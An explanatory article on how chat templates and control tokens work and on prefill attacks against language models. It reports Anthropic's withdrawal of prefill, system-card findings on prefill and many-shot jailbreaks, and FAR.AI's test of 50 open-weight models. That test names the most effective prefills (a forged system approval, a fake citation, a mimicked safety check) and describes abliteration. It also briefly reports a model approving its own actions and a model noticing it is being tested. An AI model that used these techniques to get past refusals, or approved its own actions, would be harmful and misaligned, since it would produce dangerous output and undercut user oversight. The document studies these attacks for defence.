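# Who should be allowed to write inside a model's reasoning and control tokens

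## How a conversation becomes one string of tokens, and who can write in it

A large language model works on tokens, the numbered entries of a fixed vocabulary, most of which stand for a word or a piece of a word. Apart from what it learned in training, everything the model uses in a conversation reaches it as one sequence of tokens: the instructions of the company that runs it, the user's messages, the web pages it has fetched, its own earlier answers and its own reasoning. Labels divide the sequence into segments, and some of them mark the text that follows as the model's own. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models give their earlier reasoning a kind of blanket trust, since reasoning would be useless if the model had to derive every conclusion again. Anyone who can write in those segments can therefore strongly influence the model, and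 providers' rules on who may do so differ from one product to the next.

Many people want this access for ordinary reasons. A developer who writes the first characters of an answer can make the model finish it in a format other software can read. Operators cut reasoning short to save time and money, and researchers insert sentences into a model's turns to see how it responds. The same access also helps people get output the model would otherwise refuse to give. An outsider who gets text into the wrong segment may make an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser, act against the person it works for. Banning everyone would block the ordinary uses too, and nobody could enforce the ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

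### One chat, segment by segment

Harmony, the format OpenAI designed for its open-weight gpt-oss models, is a convenient example because it has a place for every part of a conversation. Each segment begins with a control token, a reserved vocabulary entry that marks structure. A header then gives the role, which labels the source of the text. A second control token separates the header from the content, and a third closes the segment. A Chinese edition of the guide to the format, *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, includes a short conversation about the weather in Tokyo with one tool call. When the model is about to answer, its input has seven segments.

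| Order | Role in the header | Content | Usual writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date, the level of reasoning effort | provider, or whoever runs the model |
| 2 | developer | an instruction to answer in riddles, and descriptions of two tools | developer of the application |
| 3 | user | a question about the weather in Tokyo | end user |
| 4 | assistant, in the channel for reasoning | a note that the question calls for the weather tool | model |
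| 5 | assistant, addressed to the weather tool | the name of the city, as structured data | model |
| 6 | tool | 20 degrees and sunny | the tool, by way of the developer's program |
| 7 | assistant | nothing yet | software opens the segment, the model continues it |

Most open models use a chat template, a script that turns a list of messages into the single sequence the model reads. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One expects markers around each user message, while the other expects a marker for each speaker. Either would perform drastically worse with the other's markers.

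What the model does with the string is simple to state. Write the tokens so far as x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁. The model computes a probability

p(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token xₜ. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The formula has no term for who supplied a token. If the model produced the fourth segment itself, or if a developer pasted the same words there, the sequence is the same, and so is the prediction of what comes next. "If you edit the string, you edit the model's reality," as Ye and colleagues put it. People can tell their thoughts from another person's speech because only the speech comes in through the ears. A model has no counterpart to this. It has the labels, and it has whatever it can infer from the text (a passage may be unlike anything it would have written).

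The label on the empty seventh segment, the last in the sequence, prompts the model to write as the assistant. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The model itself writes some of the control tokens. The Harmony guide prints a sample output of 36 tokens, in which the model reasons briefly and then answers a simple sum. Seven of the 36 are control tokens, which the model uses to close its reasoning, open a new segment, mark it as the final answer and end its turn. The model stops reasoning by generating one particular token, so anyone who can insert that token can end the model's reasoning.

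The fifth and sixth segments, including the record of the model's own request, pass through the developer's program before the model sees them in the history. A model can only write a request to use a tool. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* leaves the rest to the developer, whose program must carry out the request and then add both the call and its result to the history.

### A control token and the same characters typed as text

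On screen, a control token usually looks like a word between angle brackets and vertical bars, and anyone can type those characters. The tokenizer, the program that converts text into token numbers, determines whether the typed version works like the real one.

Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide for developers who used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's cloud, gives a short example. A user's turn containing only the word "Hello", followed by the opening of the assistant's turn, together make seven tokens.

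| Token number | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 100264 | control token: a turn begins |
| 882 | the word "user" |
| 198 | a line break |
| 9906 | the word "Hello" |
| 100265 | control token: the turn ends |
| 100264 | control token: a turn begins |
| 78191 | the word "assistant" |

The role names here are ordinary words with ordinary token numbers. They count as roles only because they come directly after the reserved token 100264, so security depends on preventing unauthorized people from inserting that token.

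Depending on its settings, a tokenizer can turn the typed characters of a control marker into either the real control token or ordinary text. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, demonstrates this with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that marks the start of the assistant's turn with a single control token. Given the characters of that marker, the tokenizer by default returns one number, 32001, which is the real control token. With a setting added to the Hugging Face library in August 2023, it instead returns six ordinary numbers: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. A human reader sees the same text either way, but the model receives a signal that a new speaker has begun in the first case and some punctuation and a word in the second.

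Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default behaviour to SQL injection, a web vulnerability in which a database executes what a visitor typed into a form. The comparison is good because in both cases trusted structure and untrusted text are mixed into one string before anything interprets it. The tokenizer then cannot distinguish the template's markers from ones a user typed. Mistral, a French developer of open models, describes a way to avoid this. Its tokenizer converts each message directly to numbers, separately from the others, while other software, including Hugging Face's, first combines the messages into one text and then converts it.

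The name of a control token can also disrupt a conversation by accident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) was using GPT-4 to write some code when he asked it about the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model, and got a reply about obesity. The name of a control token that marks the end of a text had appeared in the conversation as ordinary characters, and GPT-4 lost track of what was being discussed. OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken, in a copy of the source code that GeneNetwork hosts, now raises an error by default when its input contains such characters, and chat products commonly filter them out.

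### From typed labels to reserved tokens

The system of roles began as an unplanned workaround. Around 2020, in the GPT-3 period, a model given only a question might respond with another question, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation. Ye and colleagues recount how people got around this by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training data included plenty of written dialogue, so the most likely text after "Assistant:" was an answer.

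Thomas (2025) found that a typed format of this sort worked very well with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 but failed with the company's earlier models, and he attributed the difference to some training in following instructions. The format also worked with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small recent base model, perhaps because it was trained on much more data. The labels therefore had an effect before anyone reserved tokens for them. This still causes trouble, because a model that learned to recognise speakers from plain text may keep doing so after it has reserved tokens to mark them.

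Rickard (2023), in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, reported on 2 March 2023 that OpenAI had released a programming interface for ChatGPT and a format called Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. Developers now sent a list of messages, each with a role, and OpenAI's servers added the control tokens. The release announcement, which Keshwani quotes, mentioned in a parenthesis "for the curious" that the model still received a sequence of tokens.

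OpenAI's original description of ChatML, which edwardzjl (2023) reposted under the title *openai's chat markup language*, presents the format in two ways. The first is a list that keeps control tokens and text as separate items, so that no text can pass for a token. The second is a single running text, which the document labels an "unsafe raw string" and describes as inherently open to injections from users who type the syntax of special tokens. The document compared this to SQL injection more than a year before Karpathy did. OpenAI still saw an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because ChatML shows the model the source of each piece of text.

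Reserved tokens prevent outsiders from producing the marker, provided that the software around the model encodes user text correctly. But models do not follow the marker as reliably as hoped: Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh it. There was an early sign of this in the ChatML document, where OpenAI explained that it had so far trained on only a few system messages and that its models gave much more weight to examples from users.

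Other developers followed, including Mistral, which had encoded its instruction labels as ordinary text in brackets. Mistral gives three reasons for replacing them with control tokens: control tokens take up less of the token count, they avoid errors where one piece of text meets the next, and they make models more robust against prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the content it processes, as if they came from its user.

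Developers added more roles as products needed them. They introduced the tool role to label the results of simple function calls, and it later became the channel through which agents receive all outside information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, shows an assistant message with a field for its recipient, in this case a Python interpreter, and a control token that introduces the field. Reasoning also got its own delimited segment, the reasoning block, in which the model works before it answers. Ye and colleagues explain that reasoning was separated because an answer should be short and clean, while useful reasoning wanders and backtracks, and one training signal cannot easily reward both. The Harmony guide advises developers not to show the reasoning channel to users, because its contents do not meet the safety standards of the final answer.

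gpt-oss also split the old system role in two. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, system now carries settings such as reasoning effort and built-in tools, while a new developer role carries instructions and the developer's own functions. Under the Harmony guide, the model should rank conflicting instructions in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. This places the assistant's own words below the user's, but the ranking covers only conflicting instructions, and forged reasoning need not contain any. It can instead present a conclusion that the model appears to have reached already.

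### Who can write where

What a person can put into the string depends mostly on the kind of access they have.

| Access | What the person can write | What remains closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | the text of user turns and any attached files | role labels, control tokens, the model's turns |
| Message API | a list of messages with roles from a fixed set, including earlier turns in the model's name | control tokens; with many providers also the start of the next answer, and the reasoning |
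| Raw completion endpoint | the whole string, control tokens included | the weights, and any checks the provider runs around the model |
| Local weights | the whole string, the template, and any token while the model is generating | nothing |

An end user normally has only the first kind. According to Ye and colleagues, if a user types a reasoning block's opening tag in a message to Claude, Anthropic's model, the software may split the tag into several ordinary tokens, so the model never receives the real control token.

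A developer who uses a message API (an interface that accepts a list of messages) can do much more, because in the basic arrangement the model keeps no memory between requests and the developer sends the whole conversation again each time. Scholars' Lab, at the University of Virginia, reproduces an example in which the code asks for the capital of France, appends the model's output to the list, adds a question about the population and sends everything back. The interface returns an error if a message has a role that is not on its list, but nothing in this arrangement makes the developer return the model's words unaltered. Providers who want that assurance have to add it, and some do so by returning reasoning only in encrypted form.

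Inventing turns in the model's name is a standard technique. Microsoft recommends that developers start a prompt with made-up exchanges between user and assistant to teach the model by example, and illustrates this with a tax adviser whose earlier answers the developer has written. OpenAI's ChatML document had suggested the more careful method of putting the examples in system messages under the names "example_user" and "example_assistant", which would have let the model distinguish them from its own earlier turns. The document also ruled out completing partial messages, which developers wanted. Prefill is text placed at the start of the model's own turn, which the model then continues as if it had written it. Each provider makes a separate decision about who can use it.

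Raw completion endpoints accept one text and continue it. Microsoft offered a preview of this for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it planned to retire as early as August 2024; GPT-4 was available only through the message interface. Developers using the preview wrote the control tokens by hand and had to keep users from doing the same. The guide recommends blocking such input, but its sample function pastes each message between control tokens without checking it. Many developers presumably copied the function unchanged.

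Anyone who runs the weights can keep or drop the distinction between roles, because it is a convention. Hugging Face documents a parameter that makes a model continue its last message, and it can also be set to continue the reasoning field. Putting text in the answer field closes the reasoning block first, so the model can't think further before it continues, while putting text in the reasoning field leaves the block open and the model continues reasoning from that text.

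Providers of closed models have the same access to their own systems. They hold the weights and write the template, and they can add text to any segment without the developer or the user seeing it. Researchers' access varies. Those inside a company may have full access, while those outside work with open weights or whatever the message API allows.

People who write web pages, emails and documents can get text into the string without access to the system. An agent fetches their text and the developer's program puts it under the tool role, where the model should treat it as information and not follow any instructions in it. They can write only in that segment, but they can put anything there, including an imitation of any other segment.

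Finally, a model can confuse its own text with the user's even without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text in its own turn that sounds like a user's command, then treats that command as genuine in later turns. This is a serious fault in an agent, because people give permission for consequential actions in the user role, and a model that makes this mistake can end up approving its own actions.

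## Prefill in Anthropic's API: offered to developers, then withdrawn

Until early 2026, Anthropic allowed and encouraged developers to write the start of Claude's next answer. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic's documentation page for the feature, called it a "unique ability" and suggested it for cases where Claude was not performing as expected. Developers needed no special setting. They ended the usual list of messages with an assistant message instead of a user message, and Claude continued from where that message stopped.

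Suppose a shop wants to extract a product's name and price from a description. The user message contains the description and asks for the two fields in JSON, a text format that puts field names and values inside curly brackets. Claude might begin with a polite sentence, and a program that parses the reply as JSON would then fail. The developer therefore adds an assistant message that contains only `{`. The software treats this bracket as the first character of Claude's answer, and Claude continues from there. The most likely continuation is a field name in quotation marks, so Claude writes something like `"name": "Desk lamp", "price": 24.50}`. The shop's program puts the opening bracket back in front and reads the result.

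Developers could also use prefill to control the content of an answer. In the code example on Anthropic's page, the user asks Claude for its favourite colour. The developer starts Claude's answer by denying that it has one, choosing green anyway and stopping at "because", so Claude has to supply reasons for the developer's choice.

The page recommended prefill for setting the output format, skipping introductory remarks and keeping Claude in character during role-play, where the character's name in square brackets could be enough. Developers also used it to resume answers that had been cut off, insert reminders in long conversations and steer around unnecessary refusals. This last use is hard to separate from misuse because a model usually refuses in its opening words, and a prefill that replaces those words works the same way whether or not the refusal would have been justified.

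### The withdrawal and the replacements

Anthropic ended the feature with the Claude 4.6 models, starting with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a request that ends with a prefilled assistant message now returns a 400 (bad request) error. The guide's stated reason is that models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. The guide does not give safety as a reason. Safety may have counted in the decision, since the change closed a known route to harmful output, but this is a guess.

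The guide goes through the common uses and suggests a replacement for each.

| Use | What the prefill contained | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | the first characters of the format | a request for the format, or structured outputs; for classification, also a tool that accepts only the valid labels |
| No introduction | the first words of the answer proper | an instruction in the system prompt to respond directly; the developer's program removes any introduction that still appears |
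| Resuming a cut-off answer | the unfinished answer | a user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks Claude to continue, or a fresh attempt |
| Reminders in long conversations | the reminder, in Claude's own turn | the same reminder in the user's turn, or context supplied through tools or when the application condenses the history |
| Unnecessary refusals | the start of a compliant answer | clear prompting in the user message |

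Most of the replacements move the developer's words out of Claude's turn and into a segment labeled as someone else's. They are weaker than prefill because Claude now reads those words as a request, which it can misread or decline. For example, an instruction to include a bracket only makes the bracket likely, whereas prefilling it guarantees it. A resumed answer may also join less cleanly, because Claude has to continue from a quotation instead of finishing its own sentence.

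Structured outputs are the exception, because they enforce a format more strictly than prefill did. A prefilled bracket fixed one character, and the model could still break the format later. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes two forms. JSON outputs constrain the whole text of the answer to a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types. Strict tool use guarantees that the arguments Claude passes to a tool match the tool's schema. Such systems usually exclude, at each step, every token that would break the schema, and the model chooses among the rest.

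A schema also gives the developer less control over content than prefill does. It can require a field called "price" with a number in it, but the model normally chooses the number. A schema is therefore much less useful to someone who wants Claude to begin with a particular sentence, for good or bad reasons.

Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs, the substitute for prefill, on Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Prefill returns an error on that model too, so they have to ask for the format in the prompt and check the result in their own code. They can use structured outputs on Claude Opus 5.5.

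The guide says Claude is now "much better at appropriate refusals", but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that it had the lowest rate of needless refusals among the Claude models compared. Four months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a rate similar to that of Sonnet 4.6 and slightly higher than that of more capable recent models. Pilot users inside and outside the company also complained of needless refusals. A developer who runs into one can still reword the request, but can no longer get around the refusal by prefilling Claude's response.

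Developers can still put complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation, such as in invented example exchanges, although newer models restrict edits to the history when an application also sends back reasoning blocks. Models older than 4.6 still accept prefill.

Anthropic later removed forced tool use, another way for developers to control how Claude's turn begins. It let them require Claude to call any tool, or a particular one, instead of replying in text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists both settings as returning an error, and they also do so on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Developers can still forbid tools or let Claude choose, and the page advises them to explain in the prompt when a tool applies. Strict tool use still guarantees the form of a call, but it can't make Claude call the tool. Developers who had replaced a classification prefill with a forced tool call therefore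 had to change their code again, most likely to use structured outputs.

### Broken integrations

Older models kept the feature, so existing code kept working until its developers switched to a newer model. One developer complained that there had been no deprecation period, and wrote a wrapper that replaces the prefill with a system-prompt instruction to start with the same text. With the wrapper, old code behaves as before only when Claude follows that instruction.

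The restriction also applied when using Claude through another company's servers. cormierjohn ran into it with Opus 4.7 on the data platform Databricks, as described in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. The error message there was clear: "The conversation must end with a user message."

Some of the programs that broke had probably never used prefill on purpose. In a forum post titled *Bug*, a user of Google Antigravity, a coding tool, reported that sessions with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 started normally but crashed after several turns with an error about prefill. The user lost 130 credits without getting any useful output, and suspected that Antigravity had built a message history that ended with an assistant message. An API that supports prefill would treat such a history as a request to continue that message, so a fault like this could go unnoticed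 for a long time with earlier models.

Agno, a framework for building agents, had the same problem. Its release note of 2 April, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), mentions silent failures and malformed requests when conversations ended with an assistant turn. Agno now adds a user message to the end of any such conversation if the model does not support prefill.

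This fixes the error, but the software now writes a message in the user's name that no user wrote. Agents look to the user role for permission to take consequential actions, so the wording of that message matters. If Claude's last turn proposed something risky, Claude could read even a simple request to continue as approval. Anthropic stopped developers from writing in the model's turn, and in this case their text moved to the user's turn, which carries more authority.

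### What the system cards report about prefill

Anthropic had been measuring the misuse of prefill before it withdrew the feature. Its May 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 found prefill attacks "sometimes effective" across several evaluations. In the card's example, Claude refuses a request for dangerous instructions and the user becomes combative. The user then starts Claude's next turn with a change of mind and the first words of an answer. Claude continues with several paragraphs of detailed advice, which Anthropic attributes to the model staying consistent with the text already there.

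An internal evaluation of this weakness found it "quite serious" in an early snapshot of the model. Targeted mitigations then reduced it, though it remained slightly worse than in earlier models. Anthropic gives no attack success rate for this test, so the size of the remaining weakness is hard to judge. The company called the problem concerning and was still researching it. It said the weakness did not undermine its protections against the most serious harms, because these include safeguards separate from the model's own behaviour. Users of the chat app could not prefill.

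The same card reports a related attack, many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker supplies a long dialogue in which the assistant appears to take harmful actions repeatedly, then asks for another. On one evaluation, the model complied with requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. This attack needs only finished turns in the history, so banning unfinished ones doesn't stop it.

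The later cards explicitly distinguish partial-turn from full-turn prefill. In partial-turn prefill, the conversation ends with an incomplete assistant turn, which the model has to complete. In full-turn prefill, the inserted turns are complete and the model starts a new one. Anthropic calls the partial version more powerful, probably because a model starting a new turn can still refuse or take back what it appears to have said.

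For Opus 4.6, Anthropic scored only vulnerability to full-turn prefill, which was slightly lower than for Opus 4.5. The score comes from an automated audit in which another model sets up scenarios and probes the model under test. The auditor, a version of Opus 4.5 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, ran about 2,400 investigations based on about 770 scenario descriptions.

Sonnet 5, by contrast, was more susceptible to inserted harmful turns than Sonnet 4.6 in an audit of about 2,900 investigations. Anthropic describes the behaviour as still rare, and comparable to that of other Claude models from the past year. Sonnet 5 was also more susceptible to harmful system prompts, even though it was better aligned than its predecessor overall. General improvements in a model's behaviour do not seem to automatically make it more resistant to words inserted in its own turns.

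These results can't be read as a trend from Opus 4 to Sonnet 5, because Anthropic changes the scenarios and the auditor between cards. It says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models within one audit. About 6% of Sonnet 5's transcripts also included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. In one of them, prefilled text had placed the model in a scenario about a rogue AI, and its reasoning described this as "obviously a scenario designed to test" whether it would keep complying. A model may behave better when it recognises that a history is staged, so the low rates could somewhat understate how often it would misbehave with a convincing one.

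### Why Anthropic still tests an attack its API blocks

Anthropic's auditor can still use partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6, although outside developers cannot. Anthropic says this provides "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself and reveal related information. The model that scores the transcripts is told that behaviour after a partial-turn prefill is not an opportunity for real-world misuse and should not count towards many of the criteria. The technique therefore mostly helps Anthropic examine the model and contributes little to the estimate of public risk. Anthropic also told the auditor to use full-turn prefill more often than in past audits and partial-turn prefill less often.

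Full-turn prefill matters because any developer with API access can still insert complete turns. It also reproduces a situation that can arise without an attacker. An agent that has made a bad decision sees it in its history at every later step and may continue in the same way. The Sonnet 5 audit included scenarios that continued real sessions in which a model had acted destructively or recklessly. Another 86 scenarios began with real sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine Anthropic and its safety work. Sonnet 5's behavior in these scenarios is relevant to ordinary use, regardless of who wrote the earlier turns.

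There is also a case for continuing to test partial-turn prefill, because the API blocks it but the underlying model can still continue an unfinished turn. Anthropic says only that it is "not generally available" to external users of Opus 4.6 and newer models, which leaves room for exceptions. Outside researchers have mostly lost the ability to study these models with it. Someone who stole the weights could still use it, as can anyone running a model whose weights are public.

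## Prefill on open-weight models: FAR.AI's test of 50 models

Anthropic ended prefill by changing what its servers accept. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, because whoever runs the model controls the whole token string and can switch off any filter the developer supplies. The only safeguards left are in the weights, so the model has to refuse even when its answer already begins with agreement.

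Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested prefill attacks on 50 open-weight models and got harmful answers from all of them. Their paper, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, is the largest study of these attacks so far.

### Why the first few words matter

Call the request x and the tokens of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on. In a prefill attack, someone else fixes the first k tokens, written ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and the model M starts at token k+1:

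yₖ₊₁ ~ P_M( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The sign ~ means the software draws the token from the distribution on the right. The weights and the request are unchanged, but the model now continues from the start of a compliant answer.

This would do little damage if models were as ready to refuse in the middle of an answer as at the beginning. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that they are not. Safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens and leaves the later ones much as they were, a problem they call shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

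P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Model | Starts to comply | Continues once started | Harmful answer without prefill | Harmful answer with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Shallow safety training | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
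| Deep safety training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

In ordinary use, the shallow model gives a harmful answer less than 1% of the time, so it would probably pass a standard safety test. A prefill removes the first factor, and the shallow model then does no better than the untrained one.

Real models come close to the shallow case. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. Qi and colleagues then prefilled refusals into the base version of this model, which had no safety training. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. A model can therefore look fairly safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Prefilling the chat model with harmful text had the opposite effect. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when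 given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

Ordinary training does little to correct this. People don't write example answers that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own outputs, and a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings it would have to recover from.

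*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) explains why prefills work in terms of the model's internal computation. A prefill comes after the request, so it can't alter what the model has already computed about the request. The model still represents the request as harmful, but the computation that leads to refusal happens in the answer, where the attacker is writing.

### How FAR.AI ran the test

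Struppek and colleagues used 23 types of prefill, most of them new, with five variants of each type per request. A version of Google's Gemma 3 that no longer refuses requests wrote the prefills for 20 types, and simple scripts made the other three types by scrambling existing prefills. None of the 23 imitated the habits of a particular model.

The 50 models came from six providers: Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai. The main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two other models judged the responses without seeing the prefills. One scored how much each response would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes or no. The headline figures count a response only if it scored at least 4 and got a yes.

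The study reports two success rates. Best-strategy success is the share of requests for which the most effective single type of prefill worked, with five tries per request. It represents an attacker who already knows which type suits the model. Any-strategy success is the share for which at least one of the 115 prefills worked, and it represents an attacker who tries them all. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. The table gives the results for the largest model in each of the main families.

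| Model | No prefill, 115 tries | Best strategy, 5 tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 67% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 88% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 2% | 43% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
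| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefill in the reasoning | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 30% | 91% | 100% |

Prefill made the least difference for the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave harmful answers without it if asked enough times. Models such as Kimi-K2-Thinking are more worrying because they refused reliably without a prefill but almost never with one. A second set of 313 requests, covering fraud, hate and other topics, gave broadly similar results.

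Qwen3-Next Thinking is the most robust model in the table apart from gpt-oss, but that ranking depends heavily on the scoring rule. Its best-strategy rate is 32% when both judges must agree, 88% by the first judge alone and 97% by the second alone. The judges may disagree about responses that contain harmful reasoning followed by a refusal. Requiring agreement makes the headline figures cautious, but it also means small differences between reasoning models may not be meaningful.

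Larger models were not consistently safer. Any-strategy success was 97% for both the smallest Llama 3 chat model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (405 billion). Rates this close to 100% could hide real differences, but best-strategy success did not fall steadily with size either. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 82% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55% at 14 billion, then returned to 82% at 32 billion. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, vulnerability increased with size.

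### Which prefills worked

The type of prefill people usually associate with this attack, a generic promise to help, was one of the weakest, succeeding on an average of 19.6% of requests across six large models. A promise that named the topic of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The three most successful types were an imitation of an internal system message approving the request (73.7%), an invented academic citation on the topic (67.5%) and the opening line of a set of instructions (67.3%). Prefills that garbled the text, for example by reversing words or inserting emojis, mostly failed.

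Many other papers test a defence only against a short affirmative opening. A model that resists such an opening may have little protection against an attacker who spends a few minutes writing a more specific one.

### Models that reason before they answer

For most reasoning models, FAR.AI placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning block. In the successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the model wrote out the harmful content in its reasoning, often as orderly steps or working code, but then refused in its final answer. FAR.AI counts this as a success, which is reasonable for open weights because the person running the model can read the reasoning. A user of a hosted product that hides the reasoning would see only the refusal.

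The researchers also tried to skip the reasoning by inserting the token that closes it before the prefill. This raised the best strategy's success rate from 55% to 89% on Qwen3 14B but lowered it from 96% to 67% on DeepSeek-R1 671B. The newer Qwen models mostly reasoned anyway.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models behaved differently. When the prefill went into the reasoning channel, gpt-oss-120b usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused, and any-strategy success was only 25%. When the researchers left the reasoning channel empty and put the prefill in the final answer, success rose to at least 99% for both gpt-oss models, and harmful responses averaged 1,754 tokens. Even without a prefill, leaving the reasoning empty raised the success rate against gpt-oss-120b over 115 tries from 1% to 30%. Much of the model's safety therefore seems to depend on the reasoning step, which people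 also skip for innocent reasons such as speed.

Skipping the reasoning makes the model less capable. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally solves 96.2%. With empty reasoning and a prefill, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every type of prefill, and by 17 to 38 points for the three most effective ones. This would hinder an attacker who needs the model to work something out, but many dangerous requests mainly require recalling facts. The two Qwen3-Next models, which kept their normal format, lost little or no accuracy with most prefills.

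A tailored prefill avoided most of the loss in performance. gpt-oss tends to start its reasoning with a short check of whether the request is allowed. With little prompt engineering, the researchers wrote an imitation of this check that concluded the request was safe. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests, produced longer answers (2,912 tokens on average) and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. The 25% figure therefore measures resistance to generic prefills and shouldn't be taken as the model's limit. A similar imitation raised success on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32.4% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the researchers also cut its reasoning short.

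### Compared with models stripped of refusals

People who want an open-weight model without refusals can also edit it. The usual method, abliteration, compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and takes the average difference as a "refusal direction" r, a vector of length 1. It then replaces each weight matrix W that writes into the model's main internal pathway with

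(I − r rᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix. The edited matrices can no longer write anything along r, and the model mostly stops refusing. Free tools automate the procedure, and others have already published edited versions of many models.

Struppek and colleagues ran abliterated versions of three models on the same requests, with five tries per request and no prefill. Abliteration succeeded on 78% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% for gpt-oss-120b. They describe this as roughly equal to prefill with all strategies available, but that comparison gives prefill 115 tries and abliteration only five. With five tries per request, the best prefill strategy reached 32%, 87% and 91%, so abliteration did better on all three models.

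The results for answer quality were more mixed. GPT-5.2 compared the most helpful response from each method and chose the prefilled one in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b. For the Qwen3-Next models, it chose the abliterated model's response in 85.8% (Instruct) and 92.2% (Thinking) of cases. The researchers call this comparison preliminary.

The study has other limits. Its requests are fairly general and need little reasoning, so the results may not carry over to difficult technical problems. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would take experts in weapons. The researchers expect that most were, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but in this field a small error can make instructions useless. The judges were automatic, although a manual check found few mistakes. The study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover open-weight models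 released since.

### Training models to recover from a bad start

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, a situation ordinary training leaves out. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, along with ordinary requests to keep it useful. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, depending on the length of the prefill. General quality dropped only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model going from 51.8% to 49.5%.

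In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they wrote the beginning of some of the model's reasoning, making it unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model received a high reward only if it recovered from the flawed beginning and gave a good final answer.

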